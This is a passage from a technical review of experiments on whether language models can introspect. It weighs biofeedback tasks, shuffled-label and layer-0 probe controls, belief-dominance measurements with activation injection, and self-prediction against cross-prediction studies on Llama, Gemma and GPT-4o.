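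More examples can teach the model that 1 means decent, but they can't raise its score above this level unless it finds a property that fits the labels better. Accuracy on the moral direction rose quickly and then leveled off, as the formula predicts.

The score of 0.82 assumes that the model's errors are independent of errors in the labels. With a and s at 0.9, 10% of the labels don't match the property and the model misjudges 10% of the sentences. The score would be 1 if these were the same sentences and 0.8 if there were no overlap. Some overlap is likely, because the probe that defines the moral direction is trained on the model's own activations. If the model misreads "I killed the weeds in grandma's garden" as a description of cruelty, the probe may misclassify it too. A score somewhat above 0.82 would therefore not be evidence of introspection.

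### Predictions that both accounts share

If models learn a pattern in the text, they should do better with more examples. A model that monitors its activations would also do better, because it needs the examples to find out which direction the experimenter chose.

Both accounts also predict that meaningful directions are easiest. A learner can recognise a familiar concept quickly, and a monitor might more easily report a state that corresponds to one.

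A simple learning rule shows how low-variance directions can be hard to learn. The rule represents each text as a list of numbers and averages the lists for each label. It then gives a new text the label whose average has the larger dot product with the new text's list. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as a simple form of in-context learning.

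In this invented example, each text has two numbers, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive.

| Text | Numbers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.5) | 1 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | 1 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0 |
| D | (−3, −0.5) | 0 |

The averages are (1, 0.5) for label 1 and (−1, −0.5) for label 0. A new text with the numbers (−2, 0.5) should get a 1. Its product with the average for label 1 is −2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.75, and its product with the average for label 0 is 1.75, so the rule wrongly gives it a 0. The first number is irrelevant to the label, but it varies so much that the accidental difference between its averages outweighs the real difference in the second number.

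The accidental difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, while the real difference remains. If the numbers vary independently, a property with a tenth of the variance needs roughly a hundred times as many examples for the same accuracy. A rule that first put all the numbers on the same scale wouldn't have this weakness, so the difficulty depends on how a model learns.

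De Senneville and colleagues found some evidence that models favour high-variance directions, though in a task with images. They showed Ministral 3, a model that accepts both images and text, nine images with the meaningless labels "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", three of each, and asked it to label a tenth image. The model got 82.4% right, compared with 34.4% when it had only one example of each label. The information that separated the classes lay mostly in about 10 of the model's 3,072 dimensions. Removing the 15 most important dimensions lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random ones lowered it by 1.9.

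They also proved that a simplified form of attention can project examples onto the principal components of whatever is in the prompt. If language models compress sentences this way, labels from late components would be hard to learn because the model would lose much of the relevant information before comparing the sentences. A monitor might also have trouble with late components because their signals are weaker. The decline from early to late components therefore isn't evidence for one account over the other.

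Ji-An and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their task reveals metacognitive abilities beyond those in ordinary in-context learning.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts differ when the labels and the visible text come apart, or when the comparison includes an observer without the model's activations.

| Observation | If the model learns a pattern in the text | If the model monitors the activations behind the labels |
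|---|---|---|
| The labels follow no property that a reader could pick up | Accuracy is close to the baseline | Accuracy stays above the baseline, provided the model can monitor that direction |
| A sentence's label contradicts its meaning | The answer tends to follow the meaning | The answer tends to follow the label |
| An equally capable model reads the same prompt | It scores about as well | It scores worse |
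| The activations or weights change but the text doesn't | The answers don't reliably follow the change | The answers follow the change |

Random relabelling produces the kind of labels shown in the first row. A low score on them would be evidence against a general ability to read activations, but the model might still be able to monitor a few prominent directions.

The contradictory sentences allow a more precise test, which needs only sentence-by-sentence results from the ordinary task. If a model follows the meaning and its errors are independent of the mismatches, it should score s on sentences whose labels match the meaning and 1 − s on the contradictory ones. If s is 0.9, those scores are 90% and 10%, while a perfect monitor would score 100% on both. A score between 10% and 100% on the contradictory sentences would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned a subtler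 cue, such as the word "killed", that predicts the label better than the meaning does.

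## What happens when the labels no longer follow the meaning of the text?

In the biofeedback task, labels from the moral direction largely follow the meaning of the sentences, so a model can score well by judging the conduct they describe. Singh and colleagues therefore made labels that come from the model's activations but don't follow moral judgements, and tested whether Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B could predict them. Labels from principal components involve no moral judgements, so the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could predict them from the words of the sentence alone.

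### The protocol

Singh and colleagues drew 900 sentences at random from the part of ETHICS that the original study had used. They used only these sentences to find the moral direction and the components at every layer, and set aside 600 others for the task. Each run used 500 of the 600. They projected these sentences' activations onto a direction and clustered the projections into two groups, labeled 0 and 1. They then put labeled sentences in the prompt, trying every number from 0 to 499, and asked the model to label each remaining sentence separately. They did 100 runs with the 8B model and 50 with the 70B model, and averaged accuracy over runs and layers.

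They describe this as an exact reproduction of the original protocol, but Ji-An and colleagues found their directions from 600 sentences and split the projections at the median. Unlike a median split, clustering can produce unequal groups, so the majority-class baseline may be above 50%.

### Shuffling the moral labels

Singh and colleagues broke the connection with morality by random relabelling: they shuffled the human judgements among the 900 sentences before they fitted the probe. A sentence about comforting a baby might then be labelled "unacceptable" and one about theft "acceptable", though the total number of each label stays the same. Logistic regression still finds a direction, because it returns weights for any set of labels, but the direction now separates groups of sentences that were formed by chance.

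The researchers use the shuffled judgements only to fit the probe and never put them in the prompt. The prompt contains new sentences, with labels computed from the model's activations as before. These labels aren't random, since a given sentence always gets the same one, and anyone who could compute the projection could predict the label perfectly.

Both Llama models scored considerably above chance with the original moral direction, but close to the majority-class baseline with the arbitrary direction. The expected-score formula predicts this drop for a model that judges the conduct, because labels from an arbitrary direction match that judgement only about half the time.

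One possible weakness is that the direction a linear probe finds may depend heavily on chance features of the 900 sentences. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and a probe with that many weights can separate 900 sentences perfectly under almost any labels.

### What the shuffle takes away

Singh and colleagues justify random relabelling with information theory. They argue that the text carries almost no information about the relabelled target, while the target remains a valid direction in the activations. That is true of the shuffled judgements, but it isn't true of the labels in the prompt. Since y = g(f(x)), the text determines those labels completely. In the classical theory,

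I(x; y) = H(y)

where I(x; y) is the information that the text x carries about the label y, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the text. If the two labels are equally common, both quantities are 1 bit, and this is as true of the arbitrary direction as of the moral one.

The same problem affects a general condition Singh and colleagues propose, which is that a biofeedback task tests privileged access only if the text carries little information about the label while the activations carry a lot. With fixed weights, the data-processing inequality means no task can meet this condition.

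The reasoning works if "information" means usable information, which is what a limited observer can extract. A label from an arbitrary direction at layer 16 is easy to extract from the layer-16 activations, since it takes one projection and one comparison. It is probably much harder to extract from the sentence, although the labels might correlate with sentence length or a topic such as family, which an attentive reader could notice. Researchers could test how much harder it is by training a classifier on the text of the relabelled examples, or by giving the same prompt to another language model.

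### Is an arbitrary direction too hard to learn?

The low scores are evidence against monitoring only if a model that could read its activations would have scored higher. Such a model might not have, because it would still need the examples to identify which direction the experimenter had chosen.

A rough calculation shows how large this problem could be. Suppose an observer sees every activation exactly, and the activations vary independently and equally in d dimensions, following a normal distribution. The observer learns by the averaging rule from the previous section. After n examples, its expected accuracy is approximately

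accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π, where ρ = √(2n / (2n + πd))

Here ρ is the overlap between the direction the observer has learned and the true one.

| Dimensions (d) | Accuracy after 100 examples | Accuracy after 499 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 94% |
| 100 | 71% | 84% |
| 600 | 60% | 70% |
| 4,096 | 54% | 59% |

With 4,096 dimensions, an observer with perfect access to the activations would score only 59% after 499 examples. A better rule would help little, because there are so few examples relative to the number of dimensions. A language model that had the same access but learned less efficiently could easily end up near 50%.

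Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the effective number of dimensions is well below 4,096, and the true ceiling is probably higher than 59%. Researchers could measure it by training a classifier on the activations that define the new labels, using the same few hundred examples the model gets. Ji-An and colleagues used a classifier of this kind, their ideal observer, for the original directions. If the model scored 52% on the new labels, its failure would be informative if the classifier scored 80%, but we would learn very little from it if the classifier scored 55%.

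Shuffling the labels may also lower the variance of the direction the probe finds. When the sentences in each group have nothing in common, the probe can separate the groups using many small accidental differences, so it may put a lot of weight on directions along which the sentences hardly vary. Models already do badly on low-variance components, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from low variance. Comparing the moral direction with an arbitrary direction of equal variance would control for this.

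When the labels come from the final layer, a model can't monitor the relevant activations directly. Attention heads at each layer read the activations that the previous layer computed for earlier tokens, so no head reads the final layer's. The model uses those only to predict the next token. In a biofeedback prompt, the researchers have already supplied that token, so the final-layer activations for a sentence have no effect on the label the model gives it. The model could still estimate the label from earlier layers. Both research groups report averages over layers, which can hide any difference between the final layer and the others.

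### Could models monitor only meaningful directions?

Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. If they are right, an arbitrary direction would lie mostly outside that part, so we should expect a low score.

For example, suppose a model could perfectly monitor 64 of 4,096 equally varying dimensions, and nothing else. An arbitrary direction would overlap with this smaller space by about √(64/4,096), or 1/8. Even after learning everything it could from the examples, the model would label only about 54% of new sentences correctly. A model with a small amount of real monitoring would therefore score almost the same on the relabelled task as a model with none.

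Random relabelling can't rule out this limited kind of monitoring, because it removes the meaning that supposedly makes a direction reportable. It does count against a general ability to report any direction after a few hundred examples, at least in these two Llama models, though the doubts about how hard the task is still apply.

The directions that models report best are the ones a reader could work out from the sentences, and defenders of limited monitoring still have to explain why. Ordinary in-context learning explains this without further assumptions. Researchers have demonstrated it in many tasks unrelated to a model's own states, so defenders of limited monitoring need evidence that in-context learning doesn't already predict.

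Ji-An and colleagues argue for an internal source on the grounds that the dataset's human judgements are external to the model, and only the labels computed from its activations are internally accessible. But a model doesn't need the dataset's judgements to classify stealing from one's mother as wrong. It has learned from its training text what people think of such conduct, and can apply this to a new sentence. It does so by computing activations, as it does everything else, but so would any other model given the same sentence.

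### Predicting component labels from the words

Random relabelling doesn't work for principal components, because researchers compute them without human judgements that could be shuffled. Singh and colleagues instead tested how well a much more limited observer could predict the labels. For each sentence, they averaged the layer-0 embeddings of its tokens and trained a linear probe to predict, from this average alone, the label that the first principal component at one of the model's layers gave the sentence.

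The researchers trained the probe on 100, 200, 300 or 400 of the 500 sentences in a run and tested it on the rest. This let them compare it with the language model given the same number of examples. They repeated the experiment for every layer and averaged the results.

The probe's accuracy closely followed the language model's as the number of examples grew, and was typically as high or higher. Singh and colleagues report similar results for the other components.

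The probe's input is an average of context-free vectors, which ignores word order, so "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" have the same average. The probe can still detect topic, tense and vocabulary. It can also detect length to some extent, because a sentence usually has one full stop at the end. In a sentence of T tokens, that full stop contributes 1/T of the average, which is a larger share when the sentence is short.

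The way a model builds its activations helps to explain the probe's success. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so the averaged activation h̄ at any layer is the layer-0 average ē plus the sum ū of everything that the layers have added since. Projecting onto a direction w gives

w · h̄ = w · ē + w · ū

A linear probe on ē can represent the first term exactly, but it can capture the second only where the additions correlate with word choice. The first term is likely to matter more in the early layers, where few additions have accumulated. The probe may therefore do best on those layers, and averaging over layers could hide a later layer where the language model beats it. Comparing the two at each layer would be more sensitive than comparing their averages.

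The model and the probe can be equally accurate while using different cues. If each is right on 75% of the sentences, they will agree on only 62.5% of them if their errors are independent, but on nearly all of them if they follow the same cue. Comparing their answers sentence by sentence could therefore show whether the model relies on vocabulary in the way the probe does.

The layer-0 result is more direct evidence about privileged access than the shuffle, because it shows an observer without the later activations matching the model's score. The shuffle shows that the good scores on moral labels depended on something it removed, probably the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, but it doesn't test whether an outside observer could get the same scores. A second language model reading the same prompt could serve as that observer. Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context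 learning of the sentences' meaning can fully explain the above-chance scores. This is a reasonable inference for the moral labels, since they follow meaning and language models are good at classifying sentences by meaning, but it has not been tested as directly as it was for the component labels.

### Is a layer-0 probe really an outsider?

One could object that the layer-0 embeddings are part of the model. Training adjusts them along with the other weights, so a probe that uses them has access to more than the text. But the outsider in Aoki and colleagues' definition of strict privileged access knows only the model's input and output texts.

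The embeddings don't, however, give the probe any information about a sentence that a count of its words would lack. Suppose a sentence of T tokens contains the token v a total of c_v times, and that token has the embedding e_v. The average embedding is then

ē = (1/T) Σ c_v e_v

with the sum running over all the tokens in the vocabulary. If the probe has weights p, its score for the sentence is

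p · ē = Σ (c_v / T)(p · e_v)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of word frequencies, with one weight, p · e_v, for each token. A linear classifier given only those frequencies could make exactly the same predictions with the right weights.

The embeddings do make those weights easier to learn. For example, "stole" and "robbed" have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned how "stole" affects the label can apply this to "robbed" straight away. A classifier that uses plain word counts has to learn about each word separately, which is a serious handicap with only a few hundred sentences. The probe's success may therefore depend partly on knowledge that the model acquired in training.

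A stricter baseline would predict Llama's labels from word counts or from another model's embeddings, such as Qwen's. The other model's embeddings would probably predict them nearly as well as Llama's, since any good language model learns that "stole" and "robbed" are similar. If only Llama's embeddings worked, the labels would depend on something specific to Llama. Even then, the probe would be using fixed facts about words, and a model that relied on the same facts would not be monitoring how it had processed a particular sentence.

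Song and colleagues' definition limits the outsider only in how much computation it may use, so the layer-0 probe qualifies. Anyone can look up the embeddings because Meta has published Llama's weights, and averaging them takes far less computation than running a sentence through all the layers. A model that does no better than this probe on the component labels isn't introspecting by this definition.

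### What remains open

Singh and colleagues say their findings raise the standard of evidence for introspective ability in language models but don't rule out some form of it. They also regard success when labels no longer follow the text's meaning as necessary but not sufficient for introspection, because such success would not show second-order computation.

Ji-An and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these controls. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the original interpretation, that the biofeedback results suggest models can monitor a subset of their activations.

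The failures of two Llama models on a reporting task also don't show what other models can do with their internal states. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tested ten models on a related task, in which they try to shift their activations while the sentence stays fixed, and found small but significant effects in three of them.

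## Can a model report how strongly it holds a belief?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) computed the labels for a biofeedback task from how strongly a model represents each of two competing answers to a question, rather than from a direction in its activations. They wanted to test whether a model forms beliefs, acts on them and monitors them, which is one item on a published list of indicators of consciousness in AI systems. They say that meeting this indicator wouldn't prove that a model is conscious. They define a belief as a representation, true or false, that arises while the model processes an input.

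The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Most of the questions came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each factual prompt with a true completion and a plausible false one. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted the true answer, then added the false answer to the prompt.

### Measuring belief dominance

A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, then ask what the capital of France is. It might give no source for the claim, or attribute it to the Encyclopedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post. The model writes a short explanation and a final answer, and the researchers record its activations at each token of the response. They focus on a band of later layers where the signal is clearest, such as layers 54 to 73 of Llama's 80.

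To find out what an activation represents, they used Patchscopes, a method that makes the model put an activation into words. They gave the model a separate text, "Sure, I will tell you about x", replaced its activation for "x" with the recorded one, and let it continue. They tried this at every tenth layer of the second run and counted the recorded activation as encoding Paris if any continuation mentioned Paris at least once.

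The belief dominance of an answer b in a response g is the share of recorded activations that encode it:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens in the response, L is the number of layers examined, and hᵢₗ is the activation at token i and layer l. The function ψ is 1 if the activation encodes b and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, a response of five tokens examined at four layers has 20 activations. If 9 of them encode Paris and 4 encode Rome, then BD(Paris) = 9/20 = 0.45 and BD(Rome) = 4/20 = 0.20. The two scores don't have to add up to 1, because an activation can encode both answers or neither.

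The researchers then sort the scores into three classes, 1 (low), 2 (middle) and 3 (high), with k-means clustering, which puts each score in the class whose average is nearest. If the class averages were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for both answers, Paris would get a 2 and Rome a 1.

Belief dominance responds to the claims in the prompt. Without a false claim, the true answer outscored the false one by a median of 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama. The false answer's score is usually close to zero when that answer isn't in the prompt. A bare false claim lowered the median difference to −0.35 in Gemma, where the false answer now scored higher, and to 0.21 in Llama. Attributing the claim to a reliable source instead of an unreliable one lowered the difference by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama.

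The measure is also connected to the model's choices. When the researchers amplified the representation of the answer the model had not chosen, its preference moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of factual trials, compared with 50% by chance. However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model agrees with an answer, since a model explaining why Rome is wrong also has to represent Rome.

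### Predicting the class

For the biofeedback task, the researchers used 300 factual questions, each in several wordings. The prompt shows 30 questions with their classes, ten from each class, followed by a new question. It presents each class as a brain-activation score, as in Ji-An and colleagues' task. The model predicts the true answer's class and the false answer's class in separate tasks.

The model answers the new question with a single number. It doesn't write the explanation from which the researchers computed the belief dominance, so the activations that determine the correct label don't exist when it makes its prediction. Even a model that could read all its current activations would have to infer from them how strongly each answer would feature in a response it hasn't written. Success would therefore be closer to predicting its own behaviour than to reporting a current state.

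With three classes, random guessing has an accuracy of 0.33. On factual questions, Llama scored 0.46 for the true answer and 0.54 for the false one, and Gemma scored 0.48 and 0.42. With two classes, Llama scored 0.67 and 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The researchers also used Winograd sentences, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", the competing answers are "flower" and "bee". Gemma scored 0.39 to 0.43 on these, and Llama scored 0.34 to 0.35, which was not significantly better than guessing. Llama's belief-dominance scores for these sentences were close together, so the three classes may have differed too little for the model to learn to tell them apart.

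The figure of 0.33 is a lenient baseline for the factual questions, because the classes weren't equally common among the test questions. Singh and colleagues, who obtained the data from the original researchers, report that the largest class held 42% of the test questions for the true answer and 57% for the false one. A predictor that ignored the question, chose the 57% class 70% of the time and chose each of the others 15% of the time would score

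0.70 × 0.57 + 0.15 × 0.43 = 0.46

The prompt contained ten examples of each class, so a model couldn't learn from it which class was most common, but it could still favour that class by accident. Weighting the three classes equally in the test removes any advantage from doing so, and Llama's accuracy for the false answer then falls from 0.54 to 0.39. The other three scores hardly change, so the models learned something about the questions, though not much.

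### What two names can predict

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues considered the task hard to solve from the text because no obvious surface pattern in the questions correlated with the classes. Singh and colleagues tested this with linear probes given almost none of the text. One probe received the layer-0 embeddings of the question's subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome" in the example). The other received the true and false answers ("Paris" and "Rome"). Neither received the question itself, the source of the claim, or any sign that two answers conflicted.

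They trained the probes on 450 of the 900 items, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 15 random splits. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on the ordinary test questions, and the second is accuracy with the classes balanced.

| Label to predict | Language model | Probe on subject and false answer | Probe on true and false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
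| Llama, false answer | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
| Gemma, true answer | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| Gemma, false answer | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.48 |

Across both kinds of probe, ordinary accuracy ranges from 0.49 to 0.57 for Llama and from 0.48 to 0.57 for Gemma. The probes did at least as well as the language models on every label, although the gap for Llama's true answers is small compared with the variation between runs.

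Singh and colleagues suggest that the names predict the classes because some entities are much more common than others in training text. They cite earlier research linking an entity's frequency to how well models recall facts about it and how readily they accept a prompt that contradicts those facts. Training text states very often that Paris is the capital of France, so a prompt claiming that the capital is Rome may do little to change a model's answer. The text probably says much less about which instrument the musician Toko Yasuda plays, so a false claim that she plays the piano may change the answer more easily. A reader who knew only which names were famous could then guess many of the classes.

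They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it by predicting the classes from word counts alone. A name can also indicate the kind of question, as "Rome" and "piano" do, and false claims may be more persuasive for some kinds than for others. The measure could also favour certain names, because the researchers accepted any of an entity's recorded aliases as a match, so an entity with many aliases has more chances to appear in a continuation.

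The probes don't account for everything that affects belief dominance. They make the same prediction whether the claim about Rome comes from Britannica or Reddit, even though the source changes the scores. A language model might predict some of that difference, but so might any reader who knows that people trust an encyclopedia more than an anonymous post.

### Thirty examples against 450

The probes had 15 times as many labeled examples as the language models. The same researchers' test of the principal-component labels was a fairer comparison, because the probe and the model had the same number of examples.

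Despite this difference, a score at the models' level doesn't require access to later activations, because the two names contain enough information to reach it. The difference does matter for the claim that the models got their scores by using that information. A linear probe that had seen only 30 pairs of names might do much worse than 0.50, and a model that beat it would have used something more than the probe could learn from those examples.

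That something could be general knowledge. A language model already knows that Paris is famous and that Britannica is a respected source, whereas a probe has to learn what matters from the labels. Thirty examples could therefore be enough for the model to learn a pattern that a probe needs hundreds to find. The model would still have this advantage if the probe were also trained on 30 examples. Here too, a second language model reading the same prompt would be a fairer comparison.

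The way the data were split may also have helped the probes. The 900 items appear to be 300 questions in three wordings each: the bare claim, the reliable source and the unreliable source. All three wordings contain the same names, so they give the probes identical inputs. If the random split ignored this, about three quarters of the test items would share their names with at least one training item. A probe could then do well by memorizing the class that went with "France" and "Rome", without learning a general difference between common and rare names. With only 30 examples in the prompt, the language model could do this for about 7% of its test items.

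How much this raised the probes' scores depends on how often the three wordings of a question fall into the same class. Keeping all the wordings of a question on the same side of the split would remove the problem. Until someone does that, the probe results are good evidence that the classes are tied to particular entities, but weaker evidence that a property such as frequency explains them.

### Changing the activations without changing the text

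Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' best argument against pattern matching is an experiment that keeps the text the same. They added an activation that encoded the false answer to the model's activations while it read the new question, then compared the predicted classes with and without this injection.

They made the change at layer 20, at every token of the question after the mention of the false answer. With h as the original activation and h′ as the injected one, the new activation was

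h_new = (h + 2h′) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + 2h′‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The fraction restores the activation to its original length, so the model can't detect the injection at that point simply from an unusually large activation.

In Gemma, the injection raised the share of "high" predictions for the false answer from 17% to 47% and cut "low" ones from 54% to 20%. For the true answer, "high" predictions fell from 35% to 23% and "low" ones rose from 48% to 58%. Llama's predictions moved in the same directions, with "high" predictions for the false answer rising from 7% to 24% and "low" predictions for the true answer rising from 23% to 73%.

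The researchers reason that a model relying on surface patterns should make the same prediction with or without the injection, because it receives the same text, whereas a model that monitors its beliefs should change its prediction when those beliefs change. They therefore describe the results as preliminary evidence of monitoring.

On factual questions, the injection raised Gemma's "high" predictions for the false answer and lowered them for the true one. This also counts against the simple explanation that the injection just made Gemma more likely to write "3", the label for "high", whatever the question. That should have raised "high" predictions for both answers. Injections can make certain output tokens more likely in this way, and *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that a standard test for injected concepts could not separate this effect from introspection in Llama-3.1-8B.

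The Winograd results are less clear. Gemma's "high" predictions for the competing answer rose from 17% to 48%, but its "low" predictions fell only from 52% to 46%. For the original answer, both "high" and "low" predictions became more common. Llama answered "low" most of the time with and without the injection. The researchers suggest that the two answers' representations may overlap in these sentences, and that Llama's signal may have been too weak.

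### Does the injection show monitoring?

Singh and colleagues object that the injection shows only that the representation of the false answer affects the model's output. If Gemma has learned from the examples that prominent false answers tend to get a 3, it has to represent the false answer to apply this rule. Adding more of "Rome" to its activations may make Rome seem more prominent and so raise the prediction, even though the model is still classifying the question and isn't using any record of its own beliefs.

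The objection identifies a mistake in the original prediction. Pattern matching also depends on activations, so there is no reason to expect its results to stay the same when the activations are changed. For example, injecting a representation of "boring" while a model reads a favourable film review might well lead it to label the review unfavourable, even if the model does not monitor its internal states.

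The model's answers respond to a change that a reader of the prompt couldn't detect, so they could count as introspection under the weaker definitions. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which studies reports of injected concepts, uses a similarly weak definition. It proposes that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to answer, and it calls this a first-order account. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define introspection.

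Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report how the predictions shifted, but they don't compare them with belief-dominance scores recomputed under the same injection. The shift could therefore be in the right direction but far too large or too small. A stricter test would rerun each question with the injection in place, let the model write its full response, compute the new class and check whether the model's prediction matches it. Varying the strength of the injection would show whether predictions change at the point where belief dominance changes.

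Even a close match would not show whether the model tracks its belief or the prominence of a name. To test this, researchers could keep the questions and the injection but replace the labels in the prompt with a fact about the outside world, such as how famous the false answer is. Injecting "Rome" doesn't make the city more famous. If the model still predicted higher fame after the injection, the injection would be distorting an ordinary judgement about the text, and a similar distortion could explain the shift in predicted belief dominance.

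## Does a model predict its own answers better than another model can?

A second language model is a fairer comparison than the simple probes that matched models on biofeedback labels and belief dominance, and researchers can train it on thousands of examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model still predicts itself better, its advantage is unlikely to come from skill at reading the prompt. Binder and colleagues built their study around this comparison, called cross-prediction.

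### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues trained models on questions from six datasets and tested them on six others. The properties to be predicted stayed the same, so a model might be trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then tested on the same property with lists of animals. Before training, models did about as well as the majority-class baseline. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. It still did not beat the baseline on some properties, such as the third word of its output.

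Fine-tuning slightly changes how a model behaves, so the researchers recorded each model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of that behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

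Llama 70B predicted its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o led by 13 points when predicting its own answers, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points. A shortage of training examples doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy on Llama either, because that accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

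The second model may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the questions asked what "you" would answer even when the correct answer described another model. Binder acknowledged in an online discussion that this wording could have hurt the models trained to predict another model. He and his colleagues had assumed that thousands of training examples would remove the effect, but they hadn't tested this.

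After training, a model's predictions also partly reflected how likely its alternative answers were, although the training examples gave only its most likely answer. If a model continues a list of countries with "Peru" 70% of the time and "Chad" 30% of the time, a well-calibrated prediction of the second letter gives "e" a probability of 70% and "h" 30%. In a test with lists of animals, training Llama 70B to predict its own answers cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while cross-prediction training only cut it to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

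In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own answers and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about hypothetical answers. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was evidently not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

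The advantage had limits. Besides failing on the sentiment of film reviews, models couldn't beat the baseline when predicting the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their susceptibility to hints and follow-up questions. For example, Llama 70B learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction with 76.5% accuracy. The training also produced no consistent gains on other tests of self-knowledge and didn't help a model coordinate with copies of itself.

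### Self-simulation or a rephrased question?

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, for example by computing "Fuji" internally and then extracting the "u". A sceptic can describe the same process as ordinary two-step reasoning. Fine-tuning may teach a model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and treat the question as "What is the second letter of the word that comes next?" The model then works out the next word and takes its second letter, just as it might name the currency of the country whose capital is Lima without first writing "Peru". On this view, a model predicts itself best because it tends to answer two versions of the same question consistently.

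Binder replied that the models only have to compute a property of their answer, not repeat it. He also noted that untrained models, with the possible exception of Llama, weren't clearly better at predicting themselves than at predicting others. One might expect them to be if the hypothetical were an obvious rephrasing of the original question. Finally, he argued that even this simple strategy can teach a model something about itself if its answers differ from those of other models. For example, a model that imagines being asked whether to raise prices could find out that it favours the more profitable option, much as people learn about their values by imagining a moral dilemma.

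The first two replies are inconclusive, because the rephrased question also asks for a property, and the poor results before training don't show what the model learned in training. The third reply is better, but it turns the dispute into one about what "introspection" means, since both sides now describe the same computation.

That computation accounts for most of the results. Let a₁(s) be the first model's answer to a prompt s, and let f be the property in question. To predict itself, the model computes

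f(a₁(s))

If fine-tuning changes a model's answer, the same steps it used to predict a property of the old answer will give that property for the new one, without further training in self-prediction. If the model's probability is split between two answers, its prediction will be split too.

Naphade and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary first or second words from a list of 50. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never trained on such questions. They present this as an explanation of how introspection can emerge from ordinary training, but the rephrasing account also predicts this result.

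Whether f(a₁(s)) counts as introspection depends on the definition. It can meet Binder and colleagues' definition, but it lacks the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require. It also doesn't clearly meet Song and colleagues' standard, because a third party could give the model the original prompt and read the second character of its reply, which takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question. Binder and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the ability has no practical use in these tasks.

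The second model has a harder task. If it uses the same strategy, it computes f(a₂(s)), the property of its own answer, which is right only when the first model's answer has the same property. To do better, it has to learn from examples where the two models' answers differ, and those differences may follow no simple rule. The gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction could therefore depend a good deal on how different the two models are.

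### Comparing a model with its near-copies

A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so its statements may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to that behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by taking the similarity between models into account. Comparing a model with another is more informative when the other is a near-copy.

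"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in their random initial weights.

In the first experiment, the models compared pairs of sentences with a small difference in grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The researchers measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

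ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model in words which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable. From the probabilities of its possible answers, they calculated a second preference, ΔMeta. They could then compare how well model A's ΔMeta correlated with its own ΔDirect and with that of every other model B.

The models judged grammar well both in their answers and in the probabilities they assigned to sentences, but the two were only weakly correlated, never above 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers correlated with its own probabilities no more strongly than with those of its near-copies, and only 0.03 more strongly than with those of unrelated models. After controlling for similarity between models, the researchers found no remaining effect that they could attribute to self-access. They got the same result in a second experiment, where models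 chose between two continuations of Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, with 1,000 items of each kind.

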